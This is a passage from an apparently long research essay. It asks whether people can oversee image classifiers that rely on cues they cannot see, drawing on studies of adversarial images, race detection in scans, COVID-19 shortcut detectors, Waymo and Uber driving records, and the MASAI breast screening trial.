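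The trend was avoidable. When the researchers trained networks to rely on the parts of images that people had marked, larger changes were needed to fool them, and the changes were more concentrated on those parts. One such ResNet-50 was 14 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than an adversarially trained version, but somewhat easier to fool.

### What an overseer would notice

In most of these experiments, the task drew people's attention to the cues. Zhou and Firestone gave participants labels to choose from, and they doubt that people could easily have identified the target without some idea of the options. Even when they asked only "What is this?", they showed the 48 labels on the screen. Veerabadran and colleagues gave people two versions to compare, and Menn and colleagues removed the photograph. None of the experiments mixed a few altered pictures into a stream of ordinary ones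 to test whether people would notice them.

Participants in the study by Gaziv and colleagues did respond to the changes without a hint, but they reported the wrong animal. An overseer who does the same will approve the machine's mistake. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) looked at how often this might happen with strong attacks on an adversarially trained network. The attacks could change each color value in the small CIFAR-10 pictures by up to 8 steps out of 255. The network still got 73.7% of 10,000 pictures right.

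Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 then tried to identify the 2,629 pictures that had fooled the network. The researchers classed 727 as invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed the object named in its original label. On about 280 of the invalid pictures (39%), most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Looking harder at such a picture would not help an overseer much, because it now shows something else. The overseer would need other evidence, such as an earlier photograph of the same object.

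The remaining 1,902 pictures, 72% of the network's errors, were still recognizable enough that a person could often have corrected the network's answer. These figures are rough because there were only three human raters, all from the research team. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the full set at about 90%, assuming that people would get all the other pictures right.

An attack on an ordinary network leaves the picture looking much the same, so an overseer who checks the network's answer can see that it is wrong. But the overseer can't tell from the picture that this answer, out of thousands, is the one to check.

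People have a better chance of catching attacks that leave a visible mark. One set of photographs in Zhou and Firestone's experiments had a small patch of noise in the corner, which could make a network label a subway train a milk can. An overseer could find the patch suspicious without guessing "milk can". Zhou and Firestone expect attacks on cars or baggage scanners to rely on visible patterns like this, because even a slight rotation or resizing usually undoes the faintest patterns. An attacker who can submit image files directly has less need for a visible pattern.

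Practice might help overseers recognize such attacks. Participants in the experiment with static images became better at matching the images to the machine's labels over just eight trials. But they knew that every image had fooled a machine. On a real road, an overseer would also see stickers, graffiti and dirt that have no effect on the classifier. These experiments did not measure how many false alarms those marks would cause.

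## Can inspection find and correct a cue that people do not notice?

An auditor can test a model on thousands of pictures, alter them to see what changes its answers, and examine its internal workings. In one study of medical scans, researchers identified several of the cues behind the models' answers. In another, researchers showed that models could detect something doctors couldn't, but never found out how.

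### Race in medical scans

Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from a scan. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard networks to do it, with patients' self-reported race as the labels. They measured success by AUC, which here is the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen Black patient higher than a randomly chosen patient of another race, so guessing gives 0.5.

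The networks scored at least 0.94 on chest x-rays from the collections used in training, and at least 0.96 on those from other hospitals. They did less well on chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81), but still did far better than chance.

The researchers then checked whether known differences between groups of patients could explain this:

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
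| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these alone | 0.61 |
| Disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Disease | Use only x-rays with no sign of disease | 0.95 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the x-ray | 0.95–0.96 |
| Several factors together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | 0.64–0.65 |

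None of these factors predicted race nearly as well as the images did. Disease may still play a part, because AUC fell to 0.75 when the researchers trained a network on data with equal rates of disease across the groups. They also note that some bone may have remained visible after they removed the brightest areas.

Looking for the cue in particular parts of the image didn't help either. In most cases, a network did almost as well with one-ninth of the x-ray as with all of it. Networks also did well on x-rays filtered to leave only fine detail, even when radiologists could no longer tell that the pictures were x-rays. Saliency maps showed no region that mattered consistently. Covering the regions the maps marked lowered AUC, but never below 0.67.

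Other scans may give a different result. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined networks that predicted race from heart ultrasound videos. These networks were less accurate and did not generalize well to other hospitals. The study concluded that they probably inferred race from known differences between the groups.

A network that can learn to detect race won't necessarily use it in a diagnosis. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the x-ray study, came closer to testing whether a network does. The researchers trained a network to detect disease, froze everything except its last layer, and trained a new last layer to predict race. The new layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.86, so the disease detector had kept information about race. The test didn't show whether its diagnoses depended on that information.

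Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a model misclassified every Black patient, radiologists looking at the same scans could not tell, which seriously limits checking answers one at a time. But an auditor who knows the patients' race and correct diagnoses can compare error rates between groups without knowing how the model detects race. Gichoya and colleagues recommend such audits, though these audits can only find differences between groups that someone has thought to record.

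### COVID-19 detectors that recognized the hospital

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported that their networks could detect COVID-19 in chest x-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected a problem with the training data. The positive x-rays often came from one source and the negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources would predict the diagnosis perfectly.

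The researchers rebuilt a typical training set by combining 408 COVID-19-positive x-rays from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. Networks trained on it did very well on new x-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on x-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish x-rays, which all came from one region, also did much worse on the other set. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers eventually audited hundreds of models they had built from published descriptions.

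The researchers first used saliency maps to find the shortcuts. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the corners of the image, and the letters that label the left or right side of the body. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to make negative x-rays look positive and vice versa. It changed the lungs in ways that fit the disease, but it also changed the letters and the edges of the image.

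Finally, they edited x-rays by hand. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative x-ray multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative one by about a million, a larger increase than 996 of 1,000 random swaps of the same size produced. In another x-ray, moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in positive x-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700.

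These experiments are much stronger evidence than a saliency map alone because they show that changing the suspected cue changes the model's answer. They also required many images. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington, that such a system might appear to behave well on a handful of x-rays. At least one of the faulty models had reached several hospitals, though perhaps only for research.

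Testing at another hospital would not have exposed every shortcut. In both sets of x-rays, networks could recognize a patient's sex and whether the x-ray beam had entered from the front or back. If either was correlated with COVID-19 in both sets, a model could rely on it and still pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

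An auditor can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check for one kind of difference between positive and negative x-rays. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely used collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. Such a network can reveal a difference that people overlook, but only if someone has trained it to detect that kind of difference.

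### Explanation tools when nobody suspects the cue

DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to suspect a shortcut, and many of the cues they found were visible marks in one part of the image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested a harder case, in which the auditor doesn't know what to look for. They trained models on hand x-rays, knee x-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three cues in the pictures: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as defective if adding the cue switched its answer to the category paired with that cue more than 85% of the time.

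When a tag was present, saliency maps from defective models usually marked it, but maps from normal models often did too, even though those models didn't rely on the tag. On hand x-rays, the researchers scored how closely each map matched one that marked only the tag, with 1 for a perfect match. Maps from defective models scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the type of map, and maps from normal models scored 0.46 to 0.61. A bright spot over the tag is therefore weak evidence of a defect. The maps were unreliable for the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

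An auditor who doesn't suspect the hospital tag may look only at x-rays without one. Three of the four types of map differed considerably between defective and normal models on these x-rays, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39. But an auditor normally has no defect-free copy of the model for comparison, and the difference wouldn't point to the tag.

The researchers also tested a tool that measures how much a model's answers depend on a concept chosen by the auditor. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers chose those concepts, but it missed the blur. When they chose only ordinary medical concepts, it showed no significant difference between the defective and normal models.

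In a separate experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Among people not warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a defective model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. Even among people who were warned, only the concept tool lowered the median to 2.

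*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation tools may be able to detect unknown cues. Still, detecting that two models differ is easier than working out which cue is at fault from one model alone.

### Searching for cues inside a model

Newer tools are meant to list what a network has learned, so that an auditor doesn't have to guess. *BlueGlass* (2025) describes one method for a program that finds objects in photographs. The researchers split the network's internal activity into many separate units, collected the image regions that activated each unit most, and looked for what those regions had in common. One unit responded to hands and seemed to influence predictions of knives and phones, even in pictures where the object was absent or unclear.

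An audit might find a shortcut that nobody had suspected this way, but only if people can recognize what the regions share. In this case they could recognize a hand. If a unit responded to the pattern that reveals race in x-rays, its top examples might look like an arbitrary set of x-rays.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) presents a method intended to find shortcuts without people having to inspect each unit. The method maps how concepts inside a network relate to one another, then searches for concepts that the network relies on for a category but that rarely occur with it in an unbiased setting. It found such shortcuts for "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a network trained on ImageNet. However, it is hard to decide what an unbiased setting looks like. If the map reflects the same lopsided photographs that produced a shortcut, the search could miss the shortcut.

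*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) starts from attributes the auditor already knows are sensitive. It maps where related shortcuts appear in an image, then tests whether changing those regions affects the model's performance. This method should work best for cues confined to certain regions, which the signs of race in chest x-rays are not.

Auditors can also test for a cue they cannot see if they have some idea where it comes from. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined faint traces that cameras and image files leave in photographs. These traces can predict what a photograph shows, because people photograph different things in different ways. For example, photographers tend to use longer focal lengths for football than for plots of land.

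Their first test checks whether a network's internal representation of a picture contains enough information to identify the camera or the file's compression settings. The second checks whether those traces affect how the network categorizes the picture. A simple program assigns each test picture to a category by finding the examples that the network represents as most similar. In one version, examples from the correct category have the same compression settings as the test picture, while the other examples have different settings. The other version reverses this. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the accuracies in the two versions, the effect of the traces is

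$$\Delta = |A_1 - A_2|.$$

A network that ignored compression would score 0, while one that treated similar compression as a sign of similar content would do better in the first version.

The researchers also recompressed ImageNet so that each category tended to have its own compression settings. The more closely the settings matched the categories, the more a ResNet-50 trained on the pictures relied on compression. When the match was strong, accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed in the same way as the training set. Standard test pictures are prepared like the training pictures, so the shortcut would have raised the model's score. In the original ImageNet, the link between compression and category is far weaker.

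### Programs that predict failure

An overseer may not need to identify the cue if another program can predict when the model is likely to be wrong. In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, Han and Zhang (2025) trained "mentor" networks to predict the errors of other image classifiers. Mentors trained on the classifiers' mistakes on pictures with small adversarial changes did especially well, and could also predict mistakes on ordinary pictures and on unfamiliar kinds of picture.

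Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* for models that answer questions about pictures. They gave 17,056 questions to GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku, small commercial models that newer ones have surpassed. They counted a question as a failure if a model got it wrong on all three tries, then used GPT-5 to sort the failures into 12 types, such as miscounting or confusing left and right. When two models failed on the same question, their failures were of the same type 71% to 76% of the time.

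Hou and colleagues predicted failures from another small model's internal representation of the picture and question, along with measures of that model's uncertainty. They did not use the target model's answer. Given one question the target failed and one it got right, the predictor rated the failed one as riskier about 80% of the time. At the setting that best balanced missed errors against false alarms, the predictor caught 76% of Claude 4.5 Haiku's failures, and 41% of its warnings were correct. For GPT-5 Nano, it caught 67% of failures, but only 25% of its warnings were correct.

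A predictor of the model's failures helps an overseer choose which answers to check, and it doesn't depend on people finding the same pictures difficult. The overseer then has to trust the predictor, which may be an improvement because testers can measure how many failures it catches and repeat the test whenever the model changes. They need correct answers for those tests, though, and the results may not hold for a new camera or hospital. The predictor could also share the model's weaknesses. If both mistake a scanner mark for a sign of health, the predictor will rate the model's worst errors as safe.

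Predicting the type of failure doesn't reveal its cause, either. An overseer who is warned that a model will probably miscount knows to recount the objects, but the warning gives an engineer little idea of what to repair.

### Changing the answer or changing the cue

*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a correct explanation of a model may not show how to change its behavior. Engineers can instead correct the model's answers without changing its reliance on the cue. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates built an add-on that does this for "non-human" errors. If a network answers "Persian cat" and the add-on predicts that the network has mistaken a dog for a cat, the add-on changes the answer to the dog breed the network scored highest.

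On images of prostate tissue, the add-on reduced confusions between healthy and cancerous samples from 191 to 167. Missed cancers fell from 136 to 115, whereas on skin lesions they rose slightly. The add-on takes only 0.1 milliseconds per image and doesn't require retraining the network. But the network still relies on the same cues as before. The add-on receives only the network's scores, so it can't distinguish a confident answer based on a tumor from an equally confident one based on a scanner mark.

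Hou and colleagues also left the model unchanged, but they tried to prevent errors before it answered. They trained a small model to write hints that direct attention to the relevant part of a picture without giving the answer. If $B$ is the model's original accuracy, $R$ the share of wrong answers that hints repair and $H$ the share of right answers that they spoil, the change in accuracy is

$$(1-B)R - BH.$$

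On one set of questions about film stills, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 61.6% correctly before it was given hints. Hints corrected 34.4% of its wrong answers but made 16.0% of its right answers wrong. Per 1,000 questions, that is about 132 corrections and 99 new errors, a net gain of only 33. Most other results were better. GPT-5.2, which the researchers had not used in training the hint writer, improved from 77.2% to 83.4% on a test of mostly driving scenes. A hint may lead the model to use a better cue for one question, but it does not remove the old cue, which can still affect the next answer.

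Training on human similarity judgments changes the model itself. For example, the odd-one-out training that Lampinen and Greff described alters how models group pictures internally.

The retrained models performed better under distribution shift, but that doesn't show that the training removes any particular hidden cue. A judgment that a cat is the odd one out when shown with two trucks contains no direct information about compression traces. The model might rely on the traces less because they don't help it predict the judgment, or it might keep them and use them in other tasks. An auditor would have to test for the traces before and after retraining. Closer agreement with people could also do harm if the model loses real patterns that people miss or starts to make more of the same mistakes as its users.

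Stojnić and colleagues targeted the hidden traces directly. In one method, they randomly varied the color of the training pictures, blurred some and turned some gray. This made a ResNet-50 much less sensitive to compression and camera traces. It also raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%, and on artificially degraded pictures from 44.2% to 45.0%.

Their other method works on a finished network. They added a layer that adjusts the network's representation of each picture, and trained it against a classifier that tried to identify the compression settings:

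1. The classifier learns to identify the settings from the adjusted representation.
2. The added layer learns to make the classifier as uncertain as possible, while keeping the representation close to the original.
3. The two steps repeat, so that the layer has to hide whatever traces the classifier has learned to find.

This made the networks less sensitive to compression and to traces the researchers had not targeted, such as those left by the camera. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed the same or rose slightly. On unusual pictures, the layer often helped the networks that had been most sensitive to the traces but sometimes hurt the others. Earlier research on visible shortcuts had found that suppressing one could make networks rely more on another, but that did not happen here.

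Of these corrections, the two that target the traces come closest to removing a cue that people can't see. They reduced the traces' influence without eliminating it, and a more powerful classifier might still recover information that the added layer hides from a simple one. Removing the traces may also make networks worse at detecting AI-generated images, since networks that were more sensitive to the traces did better at that task.

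The same approach may not work for race in medical scans. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that engineers could remove the information, because networks could still identify race after every reasonable change the researchers made to the images. They recommend checking for racial bias and designing models to produce equal outcomes across groups. Engineers can attempt both without knowing which cue the networks use.

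## Does measured accuracy hold up on roads, railways and in hospitals?

If measured reliability is enough, comparing a system's results with the right answers should also work in everyday use. Driverless cars and AI breast screening now have long enough records to check this.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

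The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It also used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever it reclassified the object.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
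|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the lane beside the car |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
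| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors tracked the woman for 5.6 seconds, but the software discarded the evidence that she was crossing the road each time it changed her category. With 1.5 seconds left before impact, it planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so, and stopping in time would have required harder braking than the design allowed. The software then held off braking for one second because Uber had built in a delay to prevent emergency stops for false alarms. The operator got no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

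Even if the category had stayed the same, a label of "vehicle" or "bicycle" would have led the software to predict the wrong path, and Uber had not designed it to consider jaywalking pedestrians. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

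Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates cited this crash as an example of a non-human error, and the NTSB's findings mostly support them. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her at a lower speed, but this operator spent 34% of the driving time on public roads looking down toward a cell phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause, and poor safety management at Uber as a contributing factor.

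The operator was barely watching, so the crash is weak evidence that people can't oversee a machine that categorizes things differently from them. But even an attentive operator would have had a difficult job. They would have seen an obvious pedestrian, had no sign that the software was treating her as anything else, and had a few seconds to decide whether the car was about to brake.

Uber's earlier record gave little warning. Across all its test sites, the company had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Uber's cars had driven this 11-mile route about 50,000 times, but those trips total only about 560,000 miles, far too few to measure a death rate.

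A test with a dummy crossing away from a crosswalk might have exposed the weakness much sooner, even if nobody had examined the software's categories. Volvo, which built the car, later simulated how its emergency braking system would have responded. Uber had switched that system off during automated driving. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, the Volvo system avoided her, and in the other three it slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

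### Crash rates for Waymo's cars

Waymo's driverless taxis have a much longer record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared their crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The study, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group independent of Waymo, covers about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human-driven miles, all on non-freeway roads.

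Driverless car companies had to report even trivial bumps, but human drivers leave many crashes unreported. To make the figures comparable, the researchers read the companies' descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate divided by human rate | 95% confidence interval |
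|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Only one vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

Waymo's cars therefore had 68% fewer crashes per mile, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Other methods give similar results. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covered 56.7 million miles. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain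 Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers and 90% less frequent than for people driving the latest cars.

Waymo's own later figures cover 220 million miles through March 2026. EVwire reports that the company counted 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a difference of 45 crashes. That implies about 3 such crashes, compared with about 48 for human drivers.

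The IIHS figures are much less informative about rare events. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the period, but human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of recording none. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists rest on so few crashes that Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers or more dangerous. The average also combines different results from different cities, with Waymo's rate 76% below the human one in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco.

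Teoh and colleagues included drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers in their comparison, so their result doesn't show that the cars are safer than a careful driver. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which partly explains the low injury rate.

Driverless cars also have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared this mix across all US operators, which doesn't require knowing how far their cars drove. Single-vehicle crashes' share of driverless crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times their share of human ones, depending on how Jang counted. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the figure was 0.23 to 0.46. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, while human drivers did both equally often.

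An overseer who expected the cars to crash the way people do would therefore look in the wrong places, even though the cars are safer overall. The reports are also imperfect, because the companies write them. The company's description didn't mention the airbag in at least 18% of the crashes where Jang found a record of one going off.

### School buses

Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to stop for school buses, a problem that did not show up in crash rates. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights to pick up or drop off children. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car passed a bus that was doing this. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by that July, according to NHTSA.

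Waymo traced the problem to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software in a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on while the lights were flashing. Waymo linked the defect to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars in November 2025 and issued a formal recall the next month.

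In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Waymo's update had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

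In at least one of the later incidents, human oversight made the outcome worse because a remote worker made the decisive mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car's software sent the right question to a worker in Michigan: was this a school bus with active signals? The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

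The school bus failures weaken the case for relying on a past record. More than 100 million miles of driving could not reveal a defect that a later update introduced, and crash statistics left out violations that caused no crash. Monitoring caught the problem quickly. Waymo's first known case was on September 22, and its engineers had identified the cause by the end of October. To fix it, they had to learn how the software was interpreting the situation, and their explanation may not have covered every cause.

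In another recall, NHTSA warned that Waymo's cars might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. While Waymo worked on a repair, it restricted where its cars could drive by tightening its limits on driving in bad weather and updating its maps. Defenders of measured reliability recommend such restrictions when a system meets conditions it can't yet handle.

### Breast screening in Sweden

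Hospitals can test a system more rigorously than road operators can, by assigning patients to it at random. The MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 Swedish women either to AI-supported breast screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara rated each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest risk ratings, and one read the rest.

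According to results published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, screening found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the standard group (5.0 per 1,000). In the AI group, 1.5% of women were called back and turned out not to have cancer, compared with 1.4% in the standard group. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

Some tumors would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not always better. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. In results published in *The Lancet* in 2026, the AI group had 82 interval cancers and the standard group had 93, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse,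 but did not show that it was better.

Counting interval cancers is a good way to test a system that may rely on unfamiliar cues, because many of the tumors that both the program and the radiologists missed are eventually diagnosed as interval cancers. Researchers could count them without knowing which cues the program used or whether radiologists would recognize those cues. The trial also tested the program on women attending ordinary screening, unlike the early tests of COVID-19 detectors that had learned to recognize where an x-ray came from.

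The trial supports relying on measured outcomes, but only for the whole procedure it tested. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the results don't show what would happen if the program worked alone. They also come from one country and one program, and could differ with a new version or different mammography machines.

### Rating an AI system for trains

Where no such trial exists, an auditor may have to judge a system from examples of its work. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, ran three experiments on how people do this. Participants saw sequences of images of people near railway tracks, with red highlights on everyone an AI system had supposedly detected. Müller placed the highlights by hand to control which people the system seemed to miss.

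An instruction video explained that the system's only task was to detect people and it could not judge risks, such as whether somebody might step onto the tracks. In the first experiment, 33 participants rated the system's performance on 48 sequences, from 0 (very poor) to 100 (very good). The average rating was 95 when it detected everyone, 66 when it missed people who were relatively hard to see, and 54 when it missed people in plain view.

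Where the missed person stood affected the ratings more than anything else Müller varied. When the person was relatively hard to see, ratings averaged 36 if they were on the tracks close to the train and 82 if they were far away and off the tracks. This gap may partly reflect visibility, since nearby people are usually easier to see. But for people in plain view, distance made no significant difference, while being in the train's path still lowered the ratings.

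Participants mentioned danger in only 7% of their written explanations, less often than they mentioned a person's position. An auditor who read only the explanations could therefore underestimate how much danger influenced the scores.

These scores make sense as judgments of safety but were partly mistaken as ratings of person detection, because missing somebody on the tracks does not show that a detector is worse at detecting people than one that misses somebody elsewhere. Suppose two detectors each miss 10 people in 1,000, but eight of the people missed by the first are on the tracks, compared with one of those missed by the second. Their accuracy is the same, but the first is much more dangerous to use. An auditor should report the overall miss rate and the miss rate on the tracks separately.

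Other differences in the ratings are harder to defend. Participants gave lower ratings when the system missed people in three images out of ten than in two, but missing them in all ten did not lower the ratings further. When the system missed people in plain view, participants gave whole sequences an average rating of 54 but the individual images in them 69. A company could therefore get a better score for the same system by having auditors rate single images instead of whole sequences.

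### When errors on easy tasks are a warning

The lower ratings for failing to detect people in plain view raise the question of whether a mistake on an easy task should count for more than one on a hard task. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether mistakes on easy tasks make people use AI less. They preregistered the study, meaning that they recorded their predictions before collecting data. The study used generative AI that drew diagrams from written instructions, not image recognition.

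Each of the 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The tool failed either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, earning 50 cents if it succeeded.

More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy tasks and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. Errors on easy tasks did reduce people's expectations of how well AI would perform for them, but this had little effect on what they would pay.

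Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool with unfamiliar strengths and weaknesses if they can see clearly what those are. People rely on calculators, for example, even though no person is that good at arithmetic and unable to do anything else. The failures in the experiment followed a simple pattern, which the order of the tasks made easier to notice, but an image classifier's failures may have no pattern that people can see.

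Ignoring whether an error was easy or hard can be sensible for someone who cares only about the overall success rate. An overseer has another reason to pay attention to easy errors, because they can reveal where the remaining failures are. Suppose half of all pictures are easy for people and half are hard, and a hospital has one of two equally likely classifiers:

| Classifier | Errors on easy pictures | Errors on hard pictures | Errors overall |
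|---|---|---|---|
| Uses familiar cues | 1% | 20% | 10.5% |
| Uses a hidden shortcut | 10% | 11% | 10.5% |

If the classifier gets an easy picture wrong, the chance that it uses the shortcut rises from 50% to $10/(10+1)$, or 91%. If it gets a hard picture wrong, the chance falls to $11/(11+20)$, or 35%. Both classifiers fail equally often overall, so an easy error is no reason to expect more failures. But an overseer who checks only hard pictures would miss about 5% of the first classifier's errors and 48% of those made by the second, which uses the shortcut.

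People can therefore reasonably distrust a system that gets an easy case wrong, since the error may point to a hidden weakness. But they are mistaken if they reject a system that still outperforms the alternative, or keep avoiding it after tests have shown that the error was a rare exception.

### What safety rules ask for

US rules for driverless cars rely heavily on reports of things that have gone wrong. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. The researchers want companies to report mileage by month and location. In IIHS's statement on the study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president said the present system could not continuously monitor a large expansion.

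After the Tempe crash, the NTSB criticized federal guidance for providing no way to evaluate an automated driving system. Its recommendations included requiring companies that test such systems on public roads to submit safety self-assessments, and NHTSA (2020) answered them in a letter. The regulator may learn how the software interprets its surroundings only after a failure, as when Waymo had to describe the school bus defect for its recall.

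The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of any AI system it classes as high-risk to state how accurate the system is. The developer must also design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and override it. The Act does not require the system to categorize things as people do. Cars and trains fall mostly under separate European rules, and Müller notes that experts are still discussing how to audit AI on railways.

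The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a medical device company's plan for future software changes, including how the company will test each one.

UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for driverless vehicles, comes closer to addressing how a system perceives. Under it, developers should show that the categories a vehicle uses adequately cover the conditions in which it will operate. An assessor applying the standard to Uber's test car would have had reason to ask how the software predicted the movements of a person walking a bicycle across the road.

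## Do human-AI teams gain from having different errors?

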